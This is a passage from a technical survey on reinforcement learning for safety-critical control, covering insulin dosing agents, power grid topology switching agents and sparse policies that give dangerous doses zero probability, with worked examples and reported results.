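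Averaging can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Researchers often pair the average dose in one step with the average glucose in the previous step, so that the dose cannot influence the readings treated as its cause. But if a nurse measures 250 mg/dL at 10:20 and raises the insulin rate at 10:34, a step from 10:00 to 12:00 contains both events. This method then pairs the increase with the normal glucose from 8:00 to 10:00, and the high reading appears to result from the increase. Frost and colleagues looked for this problem in MIMIC-IV, where nurses typically raised the rate 14 minutes after a high reading and lowered or stopped it 8 minutes after a low one. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the rate change fell within the same step and so appeared in the wrong order.

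To measure the harm, the researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A moderately good agent stood in for the clinicians and generated the training data, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers trained new agents on the original data and on resampled copies, then tested them on unseen virtual patients. All the agents trained on four-hour steps did worse than the agent that generated the data, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original data. The problem did not show up in evaluations on the averaged data, which predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved.

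Very short time steps cause a different error. If a clinician sets a rate and leaves it for an hour, ten-minute steps record this as six decisions, five of them to keep the rate. An agent trained on such data learns that it can always correct a mistake ten minutes later. When the next decision is two hours away, its dose runs for much longer than intended. Evaluation remained fairly accurate with these data, but only implicit Q-learning improved on the original agent, and only modestly.

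The simulation may exaggerate the damage, because the gaps were random, whereas real clinicians check unstable patients sooner. Its virtual patients also have simpler records than real patients do. Still, the four-hour steps that did worst here are standard in sepsis studies like those described earlier.

### An output of zero keeps the dose

Many people with diabetes inject insulin several times a day and measure their glucose with finger pricks. They take a long-acting basal dose once a day and a fast-acting dose, called a bolus, with each meal. Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, present the Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA), which adjusts both. Its output $P$ is a relative change, so the new basal dose $a_k$ depends on the previous day's dose:

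$$a_k = a_{k-1} + m\,P_k\,a_{k-1}$$

The multiplier $m$ is 0.5 for type 1 diabetes and 1 for type 2. If the previous dose is 20 units and the output is −0.2, the new dose for type 1 is 20 + 0.5 × (−0.2) × 20 = 18 units. For type 2 it is 16 units. An output of zero leaves the dose at 20 units.

ABBA's inputs measure how far readings were above 180 or below 70 mg/dL, and whether glucose left the target range overnight. Its output is a weighted sum of these inputs, so if every reading was in range, the inputs are all zero, the output is exactly zero, and the dose stays the same. This creates a range in which nothing changes, like the one an absolute or fixed penalty creates in the opening example, but without a penalty to tune.

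Relative changes compound. Three outputs of −0.2 in a row take the dose from 20 units to 18, 16.2 and then 14.6, and an output of +0.2 after a single cut raises the dose from 18 to only 19.8. To stop a long drift, ABBA limits its settings to between half and twice their starting values. Another rule is meant to keep the basal dose at or above 25% of the previous day's total insulin.

For meals, ABBA adjusts the settings of a standard dosing formula instead of the dose itself. The main setting is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. If this ratio is 10, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units, before corrections for current glucose and insulin still active. An output of zero leaves the dosing rule unchanged, but the dose still depends on the meal. With the ratio kept at 10, a 90-gram meal gets 9 units before the same corrections.

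Panagiotou and colleagues compared ABBA with the same kind of formula with fixed settings, on 202 virtual adults over 90 days:

| | Type 1: ABBA | Type 1: fixed | Type 2: ABBA | Type 2: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 80.1% | 70.6% | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| Time below range | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| Time above range | 19.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 23.8% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 10.9 | 35.1 | 11.7 | 52.8 |
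| Insulin per day (units) | 43.4 | 44.2 | 56.4 | 51.0 |

ABBA did not achieve this by giving less insulin. Its virtual patients with type 1 diabetes used almost the same amount, and those with type 2 used more. In type 1 diabetes, the gain in time in range grew from 2.4 percentage points in the first four weeks to 13 in the last four.

The comparison shows the value of adapting the settings, but not whether relative changes work better than absolute doses, because no version of ABBA chose absolute doses. It also somewhat overstates ABBA's benefit in type 2 diabetes, where the starting settings came from general equations and suited some virtual patients badly. A doctor would normally correct such settings, but the fixed formula kept them for all 90 days.

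Panagiotou and colleagues argue that ABBA's actions are easy to predict, because anyone can plot each setting against glucose and get a flat line within the target range and straight slopes outside it. This is an advantage over a large neural network. However, the slopes change as ABBA learns, so a plot made one week may not be accurate the next.

### Starting from a trusted controller

Tian and colleagues use a different default. Their method, RL-AR, starts from the dose that a trusted controller would give, whether or not this equals the previous dose. In the blend described earlier, the controller's share $\beta$ depends on the state:

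$$a(s) = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}(s) + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

Suppose the trusted controller recommends 2 units and the learning agent 6. The trusted controller's share starts at 0.999 or more in every state, so the first dose is at most 2.004 units. If the share later falls to 0.5 in this state, the dose is 4 units.

The trusted controller uses a model of the patient to plan a series of doses that keeps predicted glucose within safe limits. It gives the first dose and then plans again at the next step. A separate network learns $\beta$ by shifting it in the direction that raises the estimated value $Q$ of the blended dose. States the agent visits frequently contribute more to this training, so $\beta$ tends to fall faster there and stay high in little-explored states. This is not guaranteed, because the network does not count visits, and what it learns in one state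 can affect its output in another.

The medical tests simulate a patient after a meal. In one task the agent gives insulin, and in the other it can also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The trusted controller's model is deliberately wrong in both tasks. In the insulin task, for instance, the modelled effect of insulin halves every 49 minutes instead of every 139. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes.

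| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted controller alone | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted controller plus a learned correction, without $\beta$ | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 |

After training, RL-AR also had higher returns than SAC and the trusted controller on both tasks. The third row suggests that the weight matters, because that method starts from the same controller but has nothing to limit a poor correction.

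The standard for failure may be lenient, though. The reward function adds its large penalty for failure only when glucose is below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. If the failure counts use the same limits, they exclude a patient at 20 mg/dL, who would be in mortal danger.

The protection also fades during training. On the insulin task, $\beta$ fell to about zero by the end, so the final policy was essentially the learned one. RL-AR makes learning safer, but it does not keep the final policy close to the trusted controller. A designer who wants to keep it close has to set a minimum for $\beta$ and accept some loss of return.

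### When the current dose is the dangerous one

An insulin dose that was right an hour ago can become an overdose even if nobody changes it. Suppose a person who needs 1 unit per 15 grams of carbohydrate injects 3 units for a 45-gram meal and then misses the meal. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, their glucose falls from 150 to about 30 mg/dL. The same thing can happen in intensive care when a feeding tube blocks while the insulin keeps running.

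None of the three systems has been shown to handle this. ABBA's virtual patients ate three meals and a snack every day and always followed its advice. In Tian and colleagues' tasks, every episode includes a meal, and the agent knows how long ago it was. Insulin4RL records tube feeding and intravenous nutrition, so a policy could learn to respond when they stop, but it decides only when somebody measures glucose. If it decides at 10:00 to keep the current insulin rate, the feed stops at 10:10, and the next measurement is at noon, the patient receives insulin at the old rate for almost two hours without the feed.

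ABBA can miss a steady fall in glucose because it leaves the basal dose unchanged while readings are in range. Readings of 170, 140, 105 and 75 mg/dL over a day, for example, lead to no change. The rule for the minimum basal dose can also block a needed cut. In the published pseudocode, if the new dose is below the minimum, ABBA keeps the old dose instead of raising the new one to the minimum. Suppose a person took 60 units yesterday, 16 of them basal, so the minimum is 15. After several low readings, a proposed cut to 15 goes through, but a proposed cut to 14 leaves the dose at 16. Because stronger evidence of an overdose leads to larger proposed cuts, it makes the dose more likely to stay the same.

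Falling back on a trusted controller does not remove the danger either. When Tian and colleagues varied the simulated patient, failures occurred only when insulin and its effect both faded at three eighths of the expected speed or slower. The trusted controller caused all of these failures because its model was too inaccurate. The share $\beta$ then dropped quickly and the learning agent took over, but only after the first failures.

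One safeguard is to make stopping insulin as easy as keeping the current dose. Insulin4RL does this by making stopping a separate choice, which a designer can exempt from any penalty on changes. Stopping insulin suddenly often rescues the patient, whereas stopping vasopressors suddenly is itself a hazard, so the priorities for the two drugs are almost reversed. However, people with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long.

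Designers can also test the decision to keep the current dose as strictly as any other. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe learning algorithms and found that policies which met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. They then added a filter that forecasts glucose for each of the policy's most likely actions and lowers the probability of choosing the dangerous ones. This increased time in range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms. Below 60 mg/dL, the filter ignores forecasts, blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the researchers switched the forecasts off because small errors there led to repeated, needless corrections, so the patient depends on the learned policy alone in that range.

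A forecast doesn't help if it assumes a meal that the patient doesn't get. A decision to keep the dose should therefore hold only for a set time. The system should request a new glucose reading when that time is up, or immediately if a meal or feed doesn't arrive.

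## Doing nothing by default in power grid control

Agents for power grids usually follow a fixed rule that keeps them idle while the grid is safe and activates them when a power line nears its limit, whereas LICRA learns when to act. Once activated, the grid agent picks a change from a reduced list, much as ACAS X picks from a short list of advisories.

### How switching relieves an overloaded line

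A transmission grid consists of high-voltage lines that meet at substations, where generators and consumers also connect. If a line carries more power than its thermal limit allows, it heats up and sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn, so one failure can grow into a blackout.

Operators often relieve an overloaded line by paying some power stations to produce more and others less, which they call redispatching. Changing the connections inside a substation instead costs almost nothing. A substation has at least two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. Normally everything shares one busbar, so power can pass from any line to any other. Moving some connections to a second busbar splits the substation in two and forces the power onto different paths.

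Suppose two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation, and two others carry 70 and 30 megawatts out. The line carrying 70 has a limit of 65 megawatts. If the operator connects that line and the incoming 60-megawatt line to one busbar, and the other two lines to a second busbar, the outgoing lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts and neither is overloaded. In a real grid the incoming flows would also change, so operators simulate a switch before making it.

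A substation with $n$ connections has up to $2^n$ configurations, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Half of them are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and some cut a generator or consumer off from every line. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, give the number that remain as

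$$2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of connections that are not lines. Three lines, a generator and a consumer allow 16 − 3 = 13 configurations. With 17 connections, the first term alone is 65,536. On a test grid with 36 substations, a single large substation accounts for more than 97.9% of the 66,918 possible changes, according to Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*. Changes at different substations also combine, so two substations with 13 configurations each allow 169 together.

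### The simulator and its competitions

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. RTE has also run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. The main test grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations.

Each step represents five minutes, and demand and generation follow prepared scenarios. By default, an agent can change one substation and switch one line per step, then has to wait before changing the same substation or line again. A line that stays above its limit for three steps in a row disconnects and cannot reconnect for at least ten steps. The episode ends early if any generator or consumer loses its connection. Some versions add an opponent that disconnects lines. The 2020 scoring system gives 0 points for matching an agent that does nothing and 80 for completing every scenario, with up to 20 more for keeping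 costs low.

### One decision, step by step

The load of a line is its flow divided by its limit, so 1 means full. Nearly all of the 26 agents in the survey do nothing until the highest load on the grid passes a threshold, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 and averages 0.93.

As an invented example, take a threshold of 0.95 and three lines, A, B and C. At 10:00 their loads are 0.93, 0.80 and 0.70, so the agent stays idle. At 10:05 line A reaches 0.97 and the rule calls the agent. The simulator predicts these loads for the next step:

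| Option | Line A | Line B | Line C | Highest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Split substation 1 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Split substation 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Split substation 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

A rule-based agent tries every option on its list and picks the one that keeps the load on the most heavily loaded line lowest. In this example, it splits substation 2, because splitting substation 1 would relieve line A the most but overload line B. In a learned agent, a neural network ranks the options. Some learned agents carry out the top choice directly, while others simulate the options in order of rank until they find a suitable one.

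By evening the highest load has fallen to 0.75. Many agents restore the original configuration once loads are below a lower threshold, say 0.8. The agent rejoins substation 2 if the simulator predicts a highest load of 0.73 after the change, but keeps it split if the prediction is 0.82. The default action is therefore to keep the current configuration when the highest load is between 0.8 and 0.95, and to move the grid back towards the original one when it is below 0.8.

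Returning needs its own rule partly because the list of actions is short. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* that the reduced list used by the agent that won that year's competition does not always include the changes that would undo earlier ones.

Fixed thresholds can also cause needless switching. Lehna and colleagues saw a rule-based agent change the grid back and forth for days, possibly because the load hovered around its threshold of 0.9. Some designers prevent this by setting a minimum time between returns. One agent returns only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be calm.

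### Three ways to build the short list

Experts can choose the list from experience, but they rarely document how they do so. They have also supplied general rules, such as that each busbar in use should have at least two connections, including a line.

A brute-force search needs less judgement. For the 2020 competition, a Huawei team ran many scenarios and simulated all 66,918 changes whenever the highest load passed 0.925. They recorded the best change each time and kept the most frequent ones. This gave 146 changes from ordinary runs and 62 from runs in which they deliberately disconnected important lines.

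Designers can also select for resistance to line failures. One simple rule requires at least two lines on each busbar in use, so that losing one doesn't isolate the busbar. Lehna and colleagues use simulation instead. For each change $a$, they disconnect one line $l$ at a time and record the highest load $\hat\rho(a,l)$ anywhere on the grid. They then choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_l \hat\rho(a,l)$$

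Suppose one change gives a highest load of 0.85, rising to 1.20 after the worst line failure, and another gives 0.90, rising to 1.02. Brute-force search selects the first change, while this method selects the second.

The survey lists the resulting sizes:

| Substations | Method | Original | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Two connections per busbar, including a line | 150 | 112 |
| 14 | Two lines per busbar | 178 | 73 |
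| 14 | Two lines per busbar, then a further selection | 178 | 9 |
| 36 | Expert choice | 66,810 | 786 |
| 36 | Brute-force search | 66,810 | 208 |
| 36 | Brute-force search plus simulated line failures | 66,810 | 508 |
| 118 | Expert choice | 72,107 | 978 |
| 118 | Brute-force search | 72,957 | 2,000 |

The two-line rule hardly helps on larger grids. On the 36-substation grid it would leave 65,985 changes, almost 99% of the total.

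Lehna and colleagues compared agents on this grid, with an opponent, in 24 scenarios and with 30 random seeds:

| Agent | List | Restores original configuration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 208 | No | 38.44 |
| Rule-based | 508 | No | 41.88 |
| Rule-based | 508 | Yes | 48.90 |
| Learned | 508 | Yes | 49.12 |

Adding the 300 failure-resistant changes raised the score by 3.4 points, although some of this gain may come from the longer list alone. Restoring the original configuration added another 7 points. The learned agent was no better than the best rule-based one (p = 0.85), but it decided faster.

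Van der Sar and colleagues varied the length of the list on the 14-substation grid. The table shows the percentage of time steps survived. The learned agents trained under the test conditions.

| List | Rule-based, no attacks | Learned, no attacks | Rule-based, attacks | Learned, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100 | 85.7 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| 133 | 100 | 87.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 73 | 99.7 | 77.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
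| 9 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Do nothing | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Cutting the list to nine changes roughly halved the rule-based agent's survival in ordinary operation. Under attack, the shorter list did slightly better than the longer ones, but no agent completed an episode. The shorter list also cut the rule-based agent's time per decision from about 490 to 32 milliseconds. The learned agents mostly needed 2 to 5 milliseconds regardless of list length, so speed is a weaker reason to shorten the list for them.

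### How much restraint does the agent learn?

An agent with a threshold will be sparse in time even if it has learned nothing about when to act. Van der Sar and colleagues ran the same trained agents with different thresholds, which helps to separate the rule from the learning. The table again gives the percentage of steps survived without attacks:

| Threshold in training | Run at 0.8 | Run at 0.9 | Run at 0.95 | Run at 0.99 |
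|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45.0 | 74.7 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| 0.9 | 26.8 | 68.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 0.95 | 19.1 | 66.7 | 87.3 | 95.8 |
| 0.99 | 17.8 | 58.0 | 87.3 | 97.1 |

The agent trained at a load threshold of 0.95 survived 95.8% of steps when the rule called it at 0.99, but only 19.1% when the rule called it at 0.8, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. This is partly because it had never trained on loads between 0.8 and 0.95. But the agent trained at 0.8 had trained on those loads, and it also survived much longer when the rule called it at higher loads. It could have left the grid unchanged by choosing a configuration that a substation already had. Its reward included no penalty for switching, so these results do not show whether such a penalty would have taught it to intervene less.

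At least one team used both methods. LJN, which won a 2023 competition, had a threshold and a bonus for doing nothing. During training, it received a bonus of 4 for each step when it did nothing, while the rest of its reward was at most 2 per ordinary step.

The agents learned which change to make, since a threshold without a useful response would only match the 20.9% achieved by the agent that does nothing. Simulation can also be used to choose the change, as the rule-based agent's 100% shows. The learned agent's advantage is that it takes about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 for the rule-based agent using the same list of 133 changes.

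Learned behaviour can also depend on the rules around it. One agent trained with the return rule survived 93.5% of steps with the rule and 58.9% without it. Anyone who changes a threshold or removes a rule after training therefore has to test the whole system again.

### A new short list for each state

A fixed list leaves out changes that may be useful in unusual conditions. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) instead select a new list each time the load passes the threshold. They first simulate many changes in dangerous states and train a neural network to predict the highest load one step after each change. During operation, the network makes this prediction for every change the rules currently allow, and the $K$ changes with the lowest predicted load form the list.

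A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, gives each remaining change a score $\ell(a)$. The agent combines this with the predicted load $\hat\rho(a)$:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\left(\ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\hat\rho(a)\right)$$

The settings $\beta$ and $\tau$ determine how much the predicted load affects the policy's choice. If $\beta/\tau$ is 10 and two changes have equal scores but predicted loads of 0.90 and 1.00, the policy is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to choose the first. In each state, the policy gives only a few actions a nonzero probability, but these actions can differ from state to state.

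The table compares average rewards with those of the strongest agent on each grid. On the two smaller grids, that agent simulates every option. On the largest, it is a version of LJN that only switches connections.

| Substations | Options | $K$ | PPO | New method | Decision time, new method | Decision time, strongest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 209 | 64 | 84% | 100% | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
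| 36 | 66,978 | 512 | 76% | 95% | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 | 73,357 | 512 | 17% | 62% | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the largest grid, the new method survived 435 of 2,017 steps on average, compared with 113 for PPO and 718 for LJN. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the shortfall against LJN to allowing only one change per step, although the simulator permits several. Each grid had only five test episodes, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

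PPO in this comparison had neither the short list nor the load predictions, so the gain could come from either. A test against the same agent with a fixed list of 512 actions would show whether choosing a new list in each state helps. LJN's result shows that a well-made fixed list can still do better, but its developers made that list for one grid, and moving it to another would mean repeating a search that takes a lot of computation.

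### Acting too late

An agent that acts only when the current load passes a threshold will miss dangers that have not yet raised the load. Suppose two parallel lines each run at 60% of their limit. If one fails, the other must carry 120% of its limit, but the agent stays idle before the failure because the highest load is only 60%. After the failure, it has about 15 minutes before the second line disconnects. Real operators usually follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component, so they would act before the failure. Dorfer and colleagues note that the trigger for acting could include an N-1 check.

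Acting late also leaves less time for remedies that need several steps. One agent that aims for a complete target configuration therefore has a lower threshold, 0.85.

In the survey's experiments, the highest threshold, 0.99, worked best even under attack, which seems to contradict this concern. But a fallible agent that is called earlier also has more chances to make bad changes. Van der Sar and colleagues varied the threshold only for learned agents, so their results do not show that waiting is best for an agent whose early changes are good.

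### Hazards without a remedy on the list

Brute-force search favours changes that help immediately and can miss one that only works together with another. Some overloads also have no remedy among the switching options at all. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, tested the 2022 winner on days when doing nothing would lead to overloads. They let operators set how strongly the agent prefers switching to redispatching:

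| Setting | Overload remaining | Switching | Redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatching only | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| Mostly switching | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| Switching only | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The first column is relative to doing nothing, and each of the other two is relative to the setting that used its measure most. Allowing just 3% of the redispatching removed most of the overload that switching alone left. A short list is therefore much safer if the agent can fall back on a more expensive measure.

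### Scenarios that differ from the forecast

Designers build these lists from simulated scenarios, and a change that worked there may not work in other conditions. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans from a forecast, then tested them with all wind power raised or lowered by 10%, or with wind power raised by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the interventions still reduced the overload. A small share did far worse than doing nothing, causing potentially disastrous overloads, and a few did so even when the forecast was right. Operators therefore need to test each planned change against several forecasts.

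### What operators can inspect

With a short list, engineers can check every permitted change in advance. Testing 508 changes against the failure of each of the grid's 59 lines takes about 30,000 simulations for one state of the grid. Testing all 66,918 would take almost four million. Engineers can also remove any change they consider unsafe, and operators can learn what the remaining ones do. Dogoulis and Cordy's method loses much of this benefit because a neural network generates a new list each time.

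A short list of changes can still produce many configurations. If the list has three alternatives for each of three substations, in addition to the original, the grid can be in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 configurations. Regularly restoring the original configuration means the agent starts from a familiar one more often.

A list also doesn't show when the agent will use each change. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 100 end points to copy an agent that could make 219 changes on the 14-substation grid. The agent used 149 of the changes in states with a load above 0.85, but it chose two of these far more often than the rest. The tree matched the agent's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and its choice was among the agent's top three in 99.9%.

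Over 100 three-week episodes, the tree survived 4,728 of 6,048 steps on average, compared with 3,884 for the original agent and 1,584 for doing nothing. The tree may have done better partly because it always chose the same action in the same state, while the original agent chose partly at random. The researchers did not test the original agent without this randomness.

An engineer can read the tree as a series of questions about which busbar each element is on. One branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and always leads to the same change at one substation. But the tree relies much less on line loads than the original agent, so it may choose badly when a familiar configuration occurs with unfamiliar loads. The tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safety checks before any real use.

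## Ruling out most doses in a drug-dosing policy

Power grid designers shorten the list of actions before training, or train a separate network to shorten it in each state. A policy can also shorten the list itself by giving most actions a probability of exactly zero. In drug dosing, this is meant to stop a policy that chooses partly at random from ever choosing a dangerous dose. The most common kinds of policy give every dose some probability, so they could still choose a dangerous one.

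### Why no dose reaches zero

When the doses form a list, a network usually gives each dose $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives even a terrible dose some probability, because an exponential is always positive. If one of 25 doses scores 5 and the other 24 score 0, the good dose gets a probability of 86% and each bad one about 0.6%. Together the bad doses get 14%, so over a stay with 13 decisions, the patient has an 86% chance of receiving at least one of them.

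When doses lie on a continuous scale, most policies draw them from a Gaussian distribution, which also gives some probability to doses that should be ruled out. With a mean vasopressor dose of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about one dose in 740 exceeds 0.5, which doctors consider high, and about 2% fall below zero, which is impossible. Designers can clip such doses to the nearest allowed value, but *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025) shows with a simulated robot that clipping can concentrate probability at the limits.

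The simplest solution is to always choose the dose with the highest score, which leaves only one dose in the policy's support. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, prefer to keep several good actions so the agent has an alternative if its first choice becomes unavailable. Their example is a car that needs another route when an accident blocks its planned one. In a hospital, the policy could show a doctor two or three doses of nearly equal value.

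### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a function that keeps the good options and gives the rest exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, $k$ is the largest number for which $1 + k z_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores, where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$th highest. Then $\tau$ is that sum minus 1, divided by $k$.

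Suppose three doses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The test holds for the top two doses, because 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 is more than 1.8, but not for all three, because 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 is less than 1.9. The threshold is therefore (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

Lee and colleagues connected this function to reinforcement learning. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In the general form that Li and colleagues use, the best policy in each state maximises

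$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[Q(s,a) + \lambda\,\phi\big(\pi(a|s)\big)\Big]$$

The usual choice is Shannon entropy, where $\phi(x) = -\ln x$, and the best policy is then the softmax of $Q/\lambda$. With Tsallis entropy, where $\phi(x) = \tfrac12(1-x)$, it is the sparsemax of $Q/\lambda$. For three doses with $Q$ values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the weight $\lambda$ has the following effect:

| $\lambda$ | Sparsemax | Softmax |
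|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.07 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.25 |

Without a bonus, the best policy would use only the first dose. The Tsallis bonus therefore adds doses to the policy, though fewer than the Shannon bonus does. Its effect also depends on the rewards' scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100 and leaves $\lambda$ at 1, the policy uses only one dose.

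### When a bonus allows zeros

Let $f(x) = x\phi(x)$ be the bonus from a dose with probability $x$. By Li and colleagues' general condition, every dose gets some probability if the slope of $f$ becomes infinite as $x$ approaches zero. The Shannon slope is $-\ln x - 1$, which has no upper limit, so giving a dose a small enough probability always adds more bonus than the dose's low $Q$ takes away. The Tsallis slope is $\tfrac12 - x$, which never exceeds one half, so a dose with a low enough $Q$ gets zero probability. This always happens when its $Q$ is more than $\lambda$ below the best.

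A finite slope allows some doses to have zero probability but does not guarantee it. When $\lambda$ is large, every dose has a nonzero probability, as in the last row of the table. Adding even a little Shannon entropy to a Tsallis bonus also makes every probability nonzero.

The bonus can pull the policy away from the best treatment, but only to a limited extent. Let $V^*$ be the best possible value without the bonus, $V^*_\lambda$ the best with it, and $|A|$ the number of doses. Li and colleagues prove that in every state

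$$|V^*_\lambda - V^*| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals 1, so the bound for 25 doses is 0.48 with Tsallis entropy and 3.22 with Shannon entropy. For 1,000 doses, it is 0.50 and 6.91. The bound also limits how much return the policy can lose, because the policy never loses more return than it gains in bonus. However, the bound assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum. When $Q$ is estimated from hospital records, errors in $Q$ can reduce the return by far more than the bonus does.

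Li and colleagues compared Shannon entropy on four Atari games with three bonuses that let a policy give some actions zero probability, each at its best weight. Shannon entropy did worst in three of the games. Tsallis entropy also did better than Shannon entropy on simulated robots at equal $\lambda$, but that comparison is less fair because the Shannon bonus is larger for the same $\lambda$.

### A bounded range of doses

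The continuous counterpart of sparsemax is a q-Gaussian distribution, which Zhu and colleagues define as

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp_q\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \exp_q(x) = \max\big(1+(1-q)x,\ 0\big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the distribution, $\sigma$ sets its width, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. A network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each state. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Gaussian. At $q = 0$ it becomes

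$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z}\max\!\left(1-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},\ 0\right)$$

which is zero for any dose more than $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ from the centre. Zhu and colleagues call $\sigma$ the standard deviation, so in their terms the policy excludes doses more than $\sqrt2$ standard deviations from the mean. The actual standard deviation of this curve is only about $0.63\sigma$, which puts the cut-off at about 2.24 true standard deviations.

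With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the policy can only give doses from about 0.06 to 0.34, so it never exceeds 0.5. The Gaussian exceeds 0.5 once in 740 doses. At $q = 2$ the curve has heavy tails, and 14% of doses exceed 0.5.

Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, show how this shape follows from a Tsallis bonus. If $Q$ is a downward-opening parabola in the dose, with curvature term $-\alpha a^2$, the best policy is the $q = 0$ curve, centred on the peak. The range of doses it allows has width $(12\lambda/\alpha)^{1/3}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of their version of the bonus. The range therefore narrows as $Q$ becomes more sharply peaked, and halving its width by changing $\lambda$ alone requires a $\lambda$ eight times smaller.

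### Using a wide policy to train a narrow one

Many offline algorithms train a policy by increasing the log probability it gives to recorded doses. This fails if a recorded dose lies outside the policy's range. Suppose the range ends at 0.34 and a nurse gave 0.4. The policy gives that dose a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the training loss is infinite however well the policy fits the other doses. Martins and Astudillo had the same problem with sparsemax and designed a different loss to avoid it.

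Zhu and colleagues describe two workarounds for continuous actions, neither of which worked well. One replaces the recorded action with the nearest of several samples from the policy, but with many action dimensions those samples rarely fall near the edge of the range. The other trains only on the policy's own samples, which cluster around its centre, so learning was extremely slow.

Their method, Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization, trains two policies. The wide one has $q = 2$, so it gives every recorded dose some probability. It learns from the records by minimising

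$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\ln\pi_{\text{wide}}(a|s)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \max\!\left(1+\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta},\ 0\right)$$

The weight $w$ is larger for doses that seem better than average for the state. If the setting $\eta$ is 1, a dose whose $Q$ is 0.5 above $V$ gets a weight of 1.5, and a dose whose $Q$ is 1.2 below $V$ gets a weight of zero and is ruled out.

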